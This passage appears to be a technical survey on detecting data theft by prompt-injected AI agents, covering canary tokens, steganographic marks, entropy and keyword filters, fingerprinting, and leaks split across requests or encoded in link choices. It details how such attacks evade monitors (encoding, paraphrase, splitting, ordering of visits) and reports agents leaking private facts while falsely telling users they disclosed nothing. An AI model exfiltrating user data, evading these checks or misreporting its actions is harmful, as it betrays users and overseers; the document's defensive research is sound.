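A program called grith scores an agent's actions before they run and refuses any that reach 8.0. According to grith's *Canary detection*, a canary match adds 9.5, so it always leads to a refusal. The documentation gives the example of a test request to an unfamiliar server with a canary in the web address. The request scores 1.0 for sending data, 3.5 for the unknown destination and 9.5 for the canary, or 14.0 in total. Without the canary, it would have scored 4.5, which is too low for a refusal.

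The program generates canaries of 48 hexadecimal characters, which can hold 192 bits. According to grith's *Canary tokens*, it builds each one from a UUID, a standard 128-bit identifier, and fills the remaining length with values derived from the UUID. The filler adds no randomness, so a canary has at most 128 random bits, which is still ample.

The search looks only for the exact string, so an encoded canary can get past it. It covers web addresses, network addresses, commands and the names of files that the agent writes, along with the arguments of those calls, but not the contents of files or the bodies of requests. It could detect a leak like Grok's if the canary left unchanged, but not the same text in the body of a request.

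Version 0.3.1 also makes it awkward to use a new canary for each session. The command for adding one saves the value only in its own memory and then exits, so the running monitor never receives it. Canaries added through grith's programming interface reach the monitor but disappear when it restarts. Only canaries in a configuration file survive a restart, and the monitor has to restart to load them. A harness that used a new canary for every conversation would have to register each one through the interface and resend them all after a restart. Administrators who use the file must ensure the agent cannot read it, because it contains the values in plain text.

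grith leaves the placing of canaries to its users and suggests old configuration files and unused credential files. Its documentation treats a match as proof of exfiltration. That is reasonable for a decoy in a file that nobody uses, but a canary in a live conversation also travels to the model provider and the memory store. There, a match is strong evidence of theft only if the defender has already exempted every legitimate copy.

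## Canaries that are rewritten, skipped or recognised

Data may have leaked from a session even if a monitor finds no canary in its outbound requests. Concluding that nothing leaked requires three assumptions: that the stolen data would have included a canary, that the agent would have copied the canary unchanged, and that the attacker could not have distinguished it from real data and left it out. If each assumption held in 80 per cent of thefts, independently of the others, the canary would appear in only about half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

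### Thefts that leave the canary behind

The Grok attack collected only chosen facts, so it would not have picked up a canary a few lines away from them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) found similar behaviour in attacking agents. Ghifiardi built a mock records service in which one page leaked a working key, and placed decoys near this flaw, including a backup file containing a fake key. An agent running on a small local model read the real key and exported the records in six requests without opening any decoys. This happened in both sessions with decoys, but two sessions are too few to give a rate.

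Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the leaking page with a canary credential. An agent on an even smaller model, which had been told where to look, used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions. These agents attacked a server from outside, whereas a hijacked agent takes data from its own context, but placement matters in both cases. No placement helps against a thief who wants only the name of the user's illness, because a canary doesn't fit in a single word.

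### What a canary detector caught

Chauhan and Revankar measured how often a search for planted credentials catches an attack. They tested mainly open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The attacks came from four public collections (TensorTrust, InjecAgent, BIPIA and AgentDojo), and the figures below cover only attacks they kept out of the detectors' training. They counted false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts for similar tasks.

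| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Canary text detector | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Canary text detector and incoming filter | 82% | 15% |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |

The activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state before the model writes anything. The full system raises an alarm if any of three detectors does: the probe, the canary detector, or a score that adds up small leaks over a conversation. Most of the 94 per cent therefore comes from the probe, which needs access to the model's internals. A company that rents a closed model doesn't have that access, so 71 per cent is the more relevant figure for it.

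The canary detector made no mistakes on a separate, small set of scenarios, which is also the source of its 99 per cent chance of catching a leaked decoy. The 30 per cent figure is compatible with this because it covers every attack in the benchmark mixture, including any that took no decoy or altered it first. If the detector worked equally well in both tests, a readable decoy must have appeared in only about 30 per cent of the attacks. Chauhan and Revankar don't break down the rest. Their prototype ignores tool-call arguments, so neither figure measures leaks like Grok's.

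When a detector this limited finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no data leaked. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a session leaked. If a search that catches 30 per cent of leaks finds nothing, the chance is still about 7 per cent (0.10 × 0.70 ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90)). With the full system's rates, it would fall to about 0.7 per cent.

The false alarm result is more encouraging. Zero false alarms in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, but the real rate should be far lower for exact matches on long random strings.

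### Text that changes before it leaves

A monitor can undo common encodings before it searches, but only those its developers anticipated. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this in *The Framing Gap* with a secret planted in an agent's context. An exact search missed encoded copies of the secret. A version that normalised the text first caught every encoding it was built to undo but missed one other.

A canary can also disappear with no attacker involved. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that speech recognition can mistranscribe a reference code, a browsing agent may summarise a page instead of reading it whole, and many harnesses replace the older part of a long conversation with a shorter paraphrase. The paraphrase may omit the canary, in which case a check for it would miss the theft even if the attacker copied the whole context. The harness should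 therefore add the canary again whenever it compresses the conversation.

Placement also helps canaries survive. Chocron and colleagues put canaries in various parts of web pages and ran the pages through ordinary extraction software. The eight best-surviving kinds of visible canary each survived more than 60 per cent of the time, even when a language model extracted the text.

### Canaries woven into a document

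A defender can spread an identifier through the whole text instead of adding one string. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026). One marks an existing document with unusual space characters, invisible zero-width characters, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Each type of mark carries the full 128-bit identifier, so the decoder needs only one type to survive.

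The other method, called hybrid, creates a new decoy document. GPT-2, an early language model, writes the document, and the choice of words encodes the identifier. The encoder treats the identifier as a number between 0 and 1. It divides that range among the possible next words, giving likelier words a larger share, and picks the word whose share contains the number. It then divides that share in the same way to pick the following word, and so on. A decoder with the same model and settings can retrace these choices to recover the number. The method also adds zero-width characters and look-alike letters as extra marks.

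Raz and colleagues put 100 documents per method through four tiers of transformation, from ordinary handling to deliberate rewriting.

| Tier | What happens to the text | Marked existing document | Hybrid document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying, pasting and line wrapping | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | Standard clean-up by software that receives text | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | Deliberate removal of characters that could hide a mark | 0% | 97% |
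| 4 | Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

Their abstract gives 100 per cent recovery for all methods in the first two tiers, but the detailed results show lower rates for some. The hybrid lost one document in 100, and recovery fell to 0 per cent for unusual spaces and zero-width characters, each used alone, in the second tier. The marks in the documents could still be recovered only because the look-alike letters survived.

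Removing punctuation and capital letters, which is also in the fourth tier, had almost the opposite effect. It destroyed the word-choice code and nearly all the look-alike marks but left the unusual spaces and zero-width characters fully readable, and only paraphrasing defeated all four.

Adding more marks can reduce recovery. When Raz and colleagues added unusual spaces to the hybrid, recovery in the third tier dropped from 97 per cent to zero. The clean-up deleted those spaces instead of turning them back into ordinary ones, so the decoder could no longer replay GPT-2's word choices. When the second-tier clean-up ran first, it restored the ordinary spaces and recovery was 96 per cent, but a defender can't count on an attacker to clean the text in that order.

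### Would this work on an agent's outbound requests?

Raz and colleagues designed the check for an AI service that receives uploads, or for a company proxy in front of one. They tested it on ransomware that sends stolen files to a language model to find out which are valuable. In one run with each method, the proxy recognised a marked file and cut off the ransomware's access to the model before it encrypted anything.

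A company could run the same decoder on what its own agents send out, and it would not need an AI service to cooperate because it holds the key. The method should work well when a hijacked agent attaches or uploads a whole file, because ordinary software copies the file exactly. In a leak like Grok's, the model itself writes the stolen text into a web address. Raz and colleagues did not test whether a model that copies a passage also reproduces its invisible characters and foreign letters. If the agent summarises the passage instead, the paraphrase result applies and the decoder would recover nothing.

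Most chat messages are also too short to hold the identifier, which takes up 144 bits with its length prefix. Each unusual space carries two bits, so a message would need 72 spaces, and the look-alike method would need roughly 400 characters. Zero-width characters fit into a much shorter message, but standard clean-up can remove them. The word-choice code can't protect a user's messages because it only works on text that GPT-2 writes. Woven canaries are better suited to long prose files than to conversations, and look-alike letters would break any program code that contained them.

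### Canaries carried by meaning

Since paraphrasing destroys canaries based on characters or word choices, Chocron and colleagues also tried canaries that combine properties such as a topic, a tone and a habit of speech. In their main test on conversations, they wrote five properties from a list of 30 into the text, and a classifier reported a match when it found at least three of the five. It detected 96.4 per cent of the marked conversations, and 83.1 per cent after a language model had rephrased them. The rate fell to 19.2 per cent when an adversary knew the list and rewrote every property on it.

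Marking text by its tone and topic causes false alarms, because innocent text has a tone and a topic too. The classifier wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked conversations, and 10.6 per cent of unmarked web pages in a similar test. Chocron and colleagues can tolerate this because they want a model provider to search its logs, within a narrow window of time, for the account behind a harmful agent that has read a marked text. A company that checked a million outbound requests a day with a 1.5 per cent error rate would get 15,000 false alarms daily. Its harness also should not rewrite users' messages to give them a distinctive tone.

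Their setting also has the advantage that an attacking agent does its job less well if it filters out possible canaries. When they removed identifier-like strings from everything the agent read, its success at hacking exercises fell from 46 to 27 per cent, and a filter aimed specifically at canaries cut it to 9 per cent. Data theft lacks this advantage, because someone who steals a conversation can discard every odd-looking string in it and still have the rest.

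### Making decoys look real

A decoy made from a fixed template may be recognisable by its prefix, length, randomness or invalid checksum, a final part that software calculates from the rest of the string. Chauhan and Revankar instead count how often each character follows another in real credentials of each format, add random noise to the counts, and use them to generate new strings. They then run several tests on the decoys, including whether a small neural network can tell them from real credentials. This method would produce a valid checksum only by chance, so for formats that have one, the generator would need to calculate it separately.

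The noise gives the table differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single real credential can influence it. This protects the credentials' owners, since nobody can learn much about a particular key by studying the decoys. Chauhan and Revankar stress that differential privacy does not prove that an attacker can't tell a decoy from a real key. Adding more noise strengthens the privacy guarantee but makes the decoys less realistic.

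Language models can help write decoys that imitate human habits. Reti and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write decoy passwords, and a statistical attack distinguished them from real ones 15.15 per cent of the time, compared with 29.29 per cent for decoys made by an older method. *PHANTOM* (2026) criticises existing honeytoken tools for ignoring the organisation in which a decoy will be placed, and proposes using that context to generate decoys.

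Access keys make convenient decoys because real ones are long and random, so a fake can be convincing and unique. A canary is harder to hide in a user's message, where thirty-two random characters after a question about dinner look strange. The harness can disguise the canary as a short reference number, but then accidental matches become a problem. A code such as RMA-7T4Q19, an example from Chocron and colleagues, has only about 2.2 billion possible endings. The monitor should search for a canary that short only in requests from the session where it was planted.

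### Do models recognise decoys?

Recent evidence suggests that models often recognise a decoy and take it anyway. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models short pieces of technical text, such as file listings and web traffic, and asked which lines an attacker should go for. The models chose the planted traps 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. Even when a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it attacked it 73 per cent of the time.

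This is good news for defenders, but it comes from a security vendor, and marking a line in a text has no consequences for the model. Information about decoys in a prompt can also greatly affect how well a model recognises them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19 per cent without them.

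Better imitations are harder to spot. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate entire web services. Attacking agents could report a honeypot and leave, but in most configurations they identified the simulations well under 40 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't apply directly to canaries, because a whole service gives an agent far more to examine than a single planted string.

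An attacker who writes a prompt injection can tell the agent what to leave out of the stolen data, including anything that looks like a canary. But attackers normally write the injection before seeing the conversation, so they have to guess the canary's format. Guessing is easy when a product gives every customer canaries of the same length and alphabet, as grith does. Defenders should vary the format between sessions and keep it out of public documentation.

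Realistic decoys can also fool the agent they are meant to protect. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but tried to use a canary credential it came across instead, and lost its access. A fake key in an agent's own context creates the same risk, and the alarm would look just like a theft until someone checked where the agent had sent the key.

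## Recognising conversation data in an outbound request

A canary reveals a theft only if the stolen data includes the canary. Payload inspection searches for the private data itself, so it doesn't depend on a planted string that an attacker might notice and leave out. But private data has no single form. Grok sent out a name, a place, a subscription tier and a list of questions, all of which also appear routinely in harmless requests.

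Session-shaped data is outbound content whose structure or wording matches a conversation or its account details. The term is a description, and security products have no agreed definition of it. In practice a monitor would look for these signs:

| Sign | What it looks like in a request | A harmless request with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Role-labelled turns | Passages marked as the user's or the assistant's, often in fields named "role" and "content" | A program calling a language model |
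| User prompts | Questions or instructions in the user's own words | A web search |
| Account fields | Name, email address, location, subscription tier | A delivery form |
| Credentials | An access key, a password or a login token | Logging in to the service that issued it |
| Long structured parameters | One value with hundreds of characters, often divided by separators | A link to a filtered list of products |

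Grok's request contained user prompts and account fields inside one long parameter. Nothing in Adversa AI's description suggests that the request had role labels, and the credential was only a disguise. The monitor also has to read the whole request. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes that even detailed logs often truncate long web addresses, which could remove the part containing the conversation data.

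### Patterns and keywords

A pattern describes the form of a string. For example, many access key identifiers for Amazon's cloud consist of the letters AKIA and 16 more characters, so a pattern can find one in a long request with little risk of an accidental match. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies several checks to every tool call, including one that refuses any argument containing a known credential format and another that refuses any text argument longer than 10,000 characters. Grok's request would probably have passed both, since it contained no real credential and a short conversation about someone's health fits easily into 10,000 characters.

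Programmers have used credential patterns for years to find keys left in source code, so most measurements of the patterns' accuracy come from code rather than outbound requests. The results vary widely. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine scanners. GitHub's had the best precision, at 75 per cent, but found only 6 per cent of the secrets. Gitleaks, a popular free scanner, reached 46 per cent precision, and five of the nine were below 7 per cent. In *Argus* (2025), Gitleaks raised 635 false alarms on ten popular code repositories, and another scanner, TruffleHog, raised 370.

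Narrow patterns can raise far fewer false alarms, but they miss some secrets. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested Gitleaks on 400 credentials and 700 harmless strings. Gitleaks raised no false alarms but missed 80 of the credentials. The study also found that Gitleaks rejects eight of 16 characters that routinely appear immediately after a credential in real code. Web addresses have their own separators, such as the ampersand between parameters, so a company should test its patterns on real requests before relying on them. TruffleHog recognised no Amazon key that appeared alone, but it found every one that appeared with its secret half.

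The closest measurement to live agent traffic is a test of *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026). The tool combines 134 patterns for known formats with 52 rules that also require a company's name near the value, and adds several other checks. It found 79.8 per cent of 198 values from real web applications, and 86.8 per cent of its reports were correct. Those values were in files that websites had sent to browsers, so the data was travelling in the opposite direction from a leak.

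Keyword matching is a cruder version of the same idea. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that blocks any web address containing "secret", "password", "token", "auth", "credential" or a few spellings of "API key". The filter would have blocked Grok's request only because the parameter's name, x-auth-token, contains "auth" and "token". With a neutral parameter name, the user's name, location and prompts would have passed, unless one of the prompts contained a listed word.

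The filter would also block many harmless addresses. Login and password-reset links often contain "token" or "auth", and a filter that matches parts of words would also find "auth" in the address of a newspaper's author page. GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* describes a stricter rule for code, which requires a sensitive word in the name and a random-looking value of 16 to 1,024 characters. That rule would allow the author page, but it might also miss Grok's request, because it accepts only letters, digits and a few symbols in the value, with no spaces or percent signs.

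### Entropy

Random-looking strings are often keys, or data that someone has encrypted. Many scanners therefore calculate a string's Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly it uses its characters:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c, and the sum covers each different character once. In "aabb", each of the two characters has a share of ½, so H = −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit per character. In "7f3a", each of the four characters has a share of ¼, so H is 2 bits per character. For a string of n characters, H is highest when they are all different, and it then equals log₂ n.

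The rule that Lan and colleagues tested blocks a parameter value if it is longer than 10 characters and scores over 4.0 bits per character. They give 4.5 to 5.5 as the typical range for an access key. However, the rule cannot catch hexadecimal keys, a common kind of secret, whatever their length. Hexadecimal has only 16 symbols, so a hexadecimal string can score at most log₂ 16, which is exactly 4.0.

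A value of 16 characters or fewer cannot exceed 4.0 either, even if no character repeats. The rule therefore never fires on values of 11 to 16 characters, although it nominally covers them. At 17 characters, it fires only if all 17 are different, since a single repeated character lowers the score to 3.97. A random string of 17 letters and digits has no repeats about 9 per cent of the time. To reach 5.5, the top of the supposedly typical range, a key must have at least 46 characters.

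These examples show how the rule treats different kinds of value:

| Value | Length | Bits per character | Over 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hexadecimal key | Any | At most 4.0 | No |
| SECRET_API_KEY_12345, a sample key in *Silent Egress* | 20 | 3.85 | No |
| can i take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets | 48 | 4.01 | Yes |
| Sam Reed, Leeds, Premium, My knee hurts at night. Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets? | 96 | 4.38 | Yes |
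| The alphabet in order | 26 | 4.70 | Yes |

The alphabet gets the highest possible score for its length because the formula ignores the order of the characters. The rule would block the fourth value, an invented version of what Grok sent, but it would also block the third, an ordinary search. Long passages of English tend to score slightly above 4.0, so the rule blocks almost any long piece of writing, whether or not it is a stolen conversation.

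Lowering the limit to catch hexadecimal keys would make this worse. According to the scanner *detect-secrets*, lower limits find more secrets but create more false alarms. The scanner has separate limits for hexadecimal and base64 strings, and it can filter out strings that are probably identifiers. *Rare Not Random* considers replacing entropy with byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to split text into common fragments. Ordinary words split into a few fragments and random strings into many, so the method could distinguish a search from a key. But conversations also consist of ordinary words, so a scanner that was better at ignoring them would miss more leaks like Grok's.

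Entropy is more useful when the agent encrypts the data before sending it, because pattern and keyword searches would then find nothing readable. A long base64 string of encrypted data approaches 6 bits per character, well above English text. But the score can't distinguish a stolen conversation from a compressed image or a login cookie.

### How the two filters did in *Silent Egress*

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, built a small agent around qwen2.5:7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They put made-up secrets directly into its context and asked it to summarise a web page. The harness automatically added the page's title, description and text to the context, and the page contained instructions to open a second web address that included the secret. The researchers' server recorded the requests it received.

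The researchers hid the instructions in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and data reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 per cent). A monitor that read only the agent's visible answers would have missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks, because those answers gave no sign of the leak.

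The 88.1 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how often a current product would leak, because the experiment used one small model with a minimal system prompt. Lan and colleagues describe this set-up as favourable to the attacker. They suspect that more capable models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more reliably, but they did not test any.

They tested the filters on a single combination: instructions in the body of the page, direct delivery and a whole secret.

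| Condition, 30 runs each | Runs with an attempted leak | Attempts blocked | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy rule | 0 | None to block | 0 |

Both filters appear to have worked perfectly, but the number of attempts in the first column also fell, from 30 to 7 with the keyword filter and to none with the entropy rule. This is strange because a filter checks a tool call after the model has written it, so it should not change how often the model writes one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking parameters when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how information about the monitoring could have reached the model.

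They explain the keyword filter's result by saying that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. In that case the altered requests should have passed the filter and reached the server, but none did. This suggests that something else differed between the conditions, or that the harness counted attempts differently. By comparison, adding warnings to the prompt and marking web content as untrusted, which do change what the model reads, reduced attempted leaks only to 17 in 30.

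The test therefore doesn't measure how many leaks the entropy rule would catch. The rule had nothing to block, and it could not have blocked the sample key in the table above, which scores 3.85. The keyword filter stopped all seven attempts that reached it. But the sample key contains the words "SECRET" and "API_KEY", which real keys rarely do. If the filter tests used similar keys, they were unusually easy for a keyword filter.

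Lan and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of zero in 120 runs with harmless pages. They counted a false positive only if the agent contacted the attacker's server, which it had no reason to do after reading a harmless page. These runs confirm that the hidden instructions caused the leaks. Measuring a filter's false alarms would have required running it on ordinary searches, logins and downloads and counting how many it blocked.

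### Comparing the request with the conversation

The harness has the conversation, so it can search each outbound request for text from that session, which is a more specific check than looking for data that seems private. Searching only for whole messages would miss some thefts, because a thief may take only part of a message. Copy-detection software therefore compares short overlapping pieces of text. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) set out the standard method, known as fingerprinting, mainly for detecting plagiarism.

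The program first normalises both texts by removing spaces and punctuation and converting them to lower case. It then takes every run of k consecutive characters, called a k-gram, and converts each one into a number with a hash function. If the two texts share a hash, they almost certainly share the k-gram that produced it.

Suppose a user has typed "My knee hurts at night." and k is 5. The normalised text, "mykneehurtsatnight", has 18 characters and therefore 14 k-grams: mykne, yknee, kneeh and so on, up to night. The monitor then checks four outbound values.

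| Outbound value | What it is | k-grams shared with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, Leeds, MY KNEE HURTS AT NIGHT | A leak | 14 of 14 |
| The same text in base64 | A leak in disguise | 0, or 14 after decoding |
| nocturnal knee pain | A leak in other words | 0 |
| knee hurts at night causes | A search that the user asked for | 12 of 14 |

The method detects the first leak regardless of the parameter's name or the capital letters. It misses the paraphrase completely because the only shared word, "knee", is shorter than k. It also scores the innocent search almost as high as the theft.

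Five characters is too short for real use, since "night" alone would match many requests. Schleimer and colleagues recommend the smallest k that eliminates coincidental matches. They also show how to store only some of the hashes. The program slides a window over w consecutive hashes and keeps the smallest in each window, or the rightmost of the smallest if there is a tie. It is then guaranteed to detect any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters. With k = 20 and w = 30, that is 49 characters, or roughly ten words.

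This saving matters when a university compares thousands of essays, but it matters little when a monitor checks one session at a time. A conversation of 50,000 characters has fewer than 50,000 hashes, which take up about 400 kilobytes at eight bytes each, so the harness can keep them all and detect any shared stretch of 20 characters.

Account details are often shorter than that, so the monitor has to search for them separately. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied agents that copied a user's age, gender, income bracket and occupation into a tool call for a product offer. A memo in the context falsely claimed that the fields were compulsory. In half of the 120 sessions, the agent copied at least one field without authorisation, and in those sessions it copied an average of 3.25 of the four fields. The researchers captured the calls locally, so no data reached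 an outside party.

Dong and colleagues counted the copies by normalising both the profile and the arguments and searching for exact values. For an age, they also required a boundary on each side, so that 34 would not match inside 1348. Their prototype monitor uses the same kind of matching, and the operator can also register simple conversions. If the operator's own software turns an income of $175,000 into the label "premium", the monitor can block that label in a call to a marketing service even though the income is absent. In a small test, the monitor blocked all 21 forbidden calls and let through the three permitted ones. They present this as a check that the mechanism works, not as a detection rate.

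Overlap matching would have been the best of the three methods against the Grok attack. The hostile template called for the user's prompts, so any prompt longer than the chosen k would have matched if Grok copied it exactly. A field search could have found the name and subscription tier. If Grok had encrypted or summarised the prompts first, they would not have matched.

### Rewording and shared phrases

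In *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013), Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai tried to make fingerprints survive rewording. They used groups of words instead of characters, allowed gaps between the words, and sorted each group alphabetically. "My knee really hurts" still matches "My knee hurts", because one of its groups skips the extra word. Changing the order of the words makes no difference either.

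The test used passages from books that people had rewritten in their own words. The chance that a random confidential text scored higher than a random harmless one (the area under the curve) was 0.986 for the new method, compared with 0.923 for ordinary word fingerprints. But these were whole passages, which give the program many chances to find a match. The short phrase "nocturnal knee pain" would still share no group of words with the user's prompt.

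Shapira and colleagues also deal with false alarms caused by stock phrases. In their example, an employee's confidential email and an invitation to a poker game end with the same signature, so ordinary fingerprinting flags the invitation. They discard every fingerprint that also appears in a collection of non-confidential documents. A harness could do the same with greetings, legal notices and its own standard wording. The collection should not include pages the agent has just fetched, or an attacker could stop the monitor from looking for certain phrases by putting them on a page.

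### Harmless requests that look like leaks

Legitimate tool calls often need text from the conversation. *ContextLeak* describes this as the main drawback of checking their arguments for sensitive context, because a strict check can break the tools it protects. Three everyday cases show the problem, assuming the monitor applies each method to the whole request, including the body.

| Harmless request | Keyword filter | Entropy over 4.0 | Overlap with the session |
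|---|---|---|---|
| A support ticket with a transcript, which the user asked the agent to send | Fires if the user mentions a password or token | Fires on most long text | Matches almost everything |
| Telemetry, the usage reports that software sends to its maker | Often fires, because the report carries a login token | Can fire on base64 identifiers, but never on hexadecimal ones | Matches if the report includes prompts or account details |
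| A signed link, which gives temporary access to a private file | Often fires on a parameter name | Can fire on a base64 signature, but never on a hexadecimal one | Matches if the link appeared in the conversation |

The support ticket is the hardest case because it can have every sign of session-shaped data, including role labels, and a thief would want the same text. Only the user's request and the destination make sending it legitimate, so the monitor needs to check both. Dong and colleagues' prototype does this by listing the purposes, destinations and fields allowed for each protected value.

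Signed links are easier to handle. If the user pasted the complete link, the agent adds nothing by opening it, so the monitor can ignore the overlap with the conversation. The monitor should still examine any address the agent has altered. For telemetry, the company can register the reporting service and the fields it normally receives, then look for prompts in fields that should contain only version numbers and error codes.

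Few people have measured how often overlap matching interferes with real work. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agent harnesses that hashes normalised pieces of the text an agent reads and compares them with what it later tries to send or write. The gate refused at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Eleven scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that cases like the innocent search in the knee example are not rare. The gate also let through an attack in which the agent had rewritten the parameters.

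OpenAI avoids some of these difficulties by checking whether an address existed before the conversation did. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an index of public web addresses that a crawler builds without access to user data. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. An address containing Grok's stolen prompts would not have been in such an index, however the agent had encoded or encrypted them.

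A private signed link would normally be missing from the index as well, so this check would probably flag the same harmless link that causes problems for the other methods. The check covers only the data in a request's address, not its body. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says most known attacks on ChatGPT fail earlier because the model refuses. In the remaining cases, the system either shows the user the information about to be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI gives no figures there for how often harmless links trigger these measures.

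Some useful links also reveal information from the conversation. A help page from OpenAI gives the example of a car-search link that helps the user find a car but also discloses that they live in London. A field search would correctly report that "London" came from the conversation, but the user may be happy to share it. ChatGPT therefore asks the user to approve certain links. It asks about every link to a website that has opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI.

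## Leaks split across requests or hidden in ordinary content

Canary searches, entropy rules and comparisons with the conversation are usually applied to one request at a time. If an agent sends a password in several small pieces, each request may look normal even though the attacker gets the whole password. An agent can also hide data in the spacing of an ordinary message, or reveal it by opening one harmless link instead of another.

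### Secrets sent in pieces

In half of their 480 runs, Lan and colleagues had the hostile web page tell the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. They give the example of a 20-character key that leaves in pieces of four characters, each of which could pass for routine usage data. (Four such pieces carry only 16 characters, so the example loses the end of the key.)

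Pieces this short would get past both content filters in the same study. The entropy rule applies only to values longer than ten characters, and none of the four pieces contains a complete word from the keyword list. A comparison that looks for shared passages of 20 characters would also find nothing, and an exact search would miss a canary sent four characters at a time. Lan and colleagues tested their filters only on whole secrets, so these conclusions rest on the rules alone.

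| 240 runs in each column | Whole secret | Secret in four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent contacted the attacker's server | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) |
| Share of runs with sensitive data in the first request | 0.967 | 0.263 |
| Share of runs with sensitive data in the first three requests | 0.967 | 0.158 |

The figure of 0.158 must be wrong. Under the study's definition, a run counts if sensitive data, even a fragment, appears in any of the first three requests. That includes every run that leaks in the first request, so the share can't be lower than the first-request share of 0.263.

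The first-request figure agrees with the detailed results but is hard to interpret. The agent contacted the server in 185 of the split runs, yet only 63 runs count as leaking in the first request. If fragments count as sensitive, most of the others should have counted too. The scoring program may have failed to recognise short fragments. In that case, the drop from 0.967 to 0.263 mainly measures how well splitting hides data from a simple search, not how much less data got out. Lan and colleagues also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but give no result for it, so it is unclear how often the attacker could have rebuilt the secret.

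Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in at least 97 per cent of runs with a whole secret, wherever the instructions were hidden on the page, but in only 60 to 90 per cent with a split one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions competed with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that the model sometimes lost track of the pieces. Defenders shouldn't rely on this weakness, because current agents are much better at keeping track of long tasks than the small model in this experiment.

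A monitor can undo simple splitting by joining the values a session sends to one destination and searching the result. This works only if the monitor can put the pieces in order and separate them from the surrounding text. Lan and colleagues recommend correlating requests in this way and limiting the number of requests per session.

### Links and choices that carry data

Joining requests together doesn't expose a leak when none of them contains any private text. Ayush Paul found a flaw in Claude's web tool that allowed this kind of leak. According to Willison, the tool could open links that appeared in pages it had already fetched. A monitor would have recorded Claude following a series of short links that one unfamiliar site had supplied to its own pages. Each link stood for a letter, and together they spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found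 the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following such links. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes a similar leak, one character at a time, after OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering addresses.

The index of public addresses that OpenAI uses is harder to exploit, but an agent can still leak information through which of those addresses it opens. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to every letter and digit. Each page the agent opens can then leak one character, or about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36).

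Embrace The Red suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would stop an agent from using one page repeatedly for the same letter, but data could still leak. If the agent can open each of the 36 pages once, in any order, the order can carry up to log₂(36!), or about 138 bits, which is more than a 128-bit key. If the requests arrive in a scrambled order, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened, which is at most 36 bits. Limiting the agent to five visits per site would reduce the maximum to about 25 bits even if the order survived.

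Agents also reveal private facts through their choices, even without instructions from an attacker. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact on one website and then complete a task on another, under instructions from the user not to share personal details. In one scenario, the agent learned that the user belonged to a trade union and then registered the user for a community event. It could register through the union, through another organisation or without naming one. Agents that knew about the membership chose the union in 90.3 per cent of sessions.

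Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a private fact revealed it 61.1 per cent of the time. Shahriar and colleagues varied the fact between sessions and also ran sessions without one, to separate leaks from a fixed preference for one option. In 34.5 per cent of the leaking sessions, the agent's final answer falsely assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. Payload inspection cannot detect these leaks because the requests contain only an option that the website offers to everyone. On a page with three occupations and a general option, the choice conveys at most 2 bits, but those bits may be exactly what the user wanted to keep private.

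### Adding up leakage over a conversation

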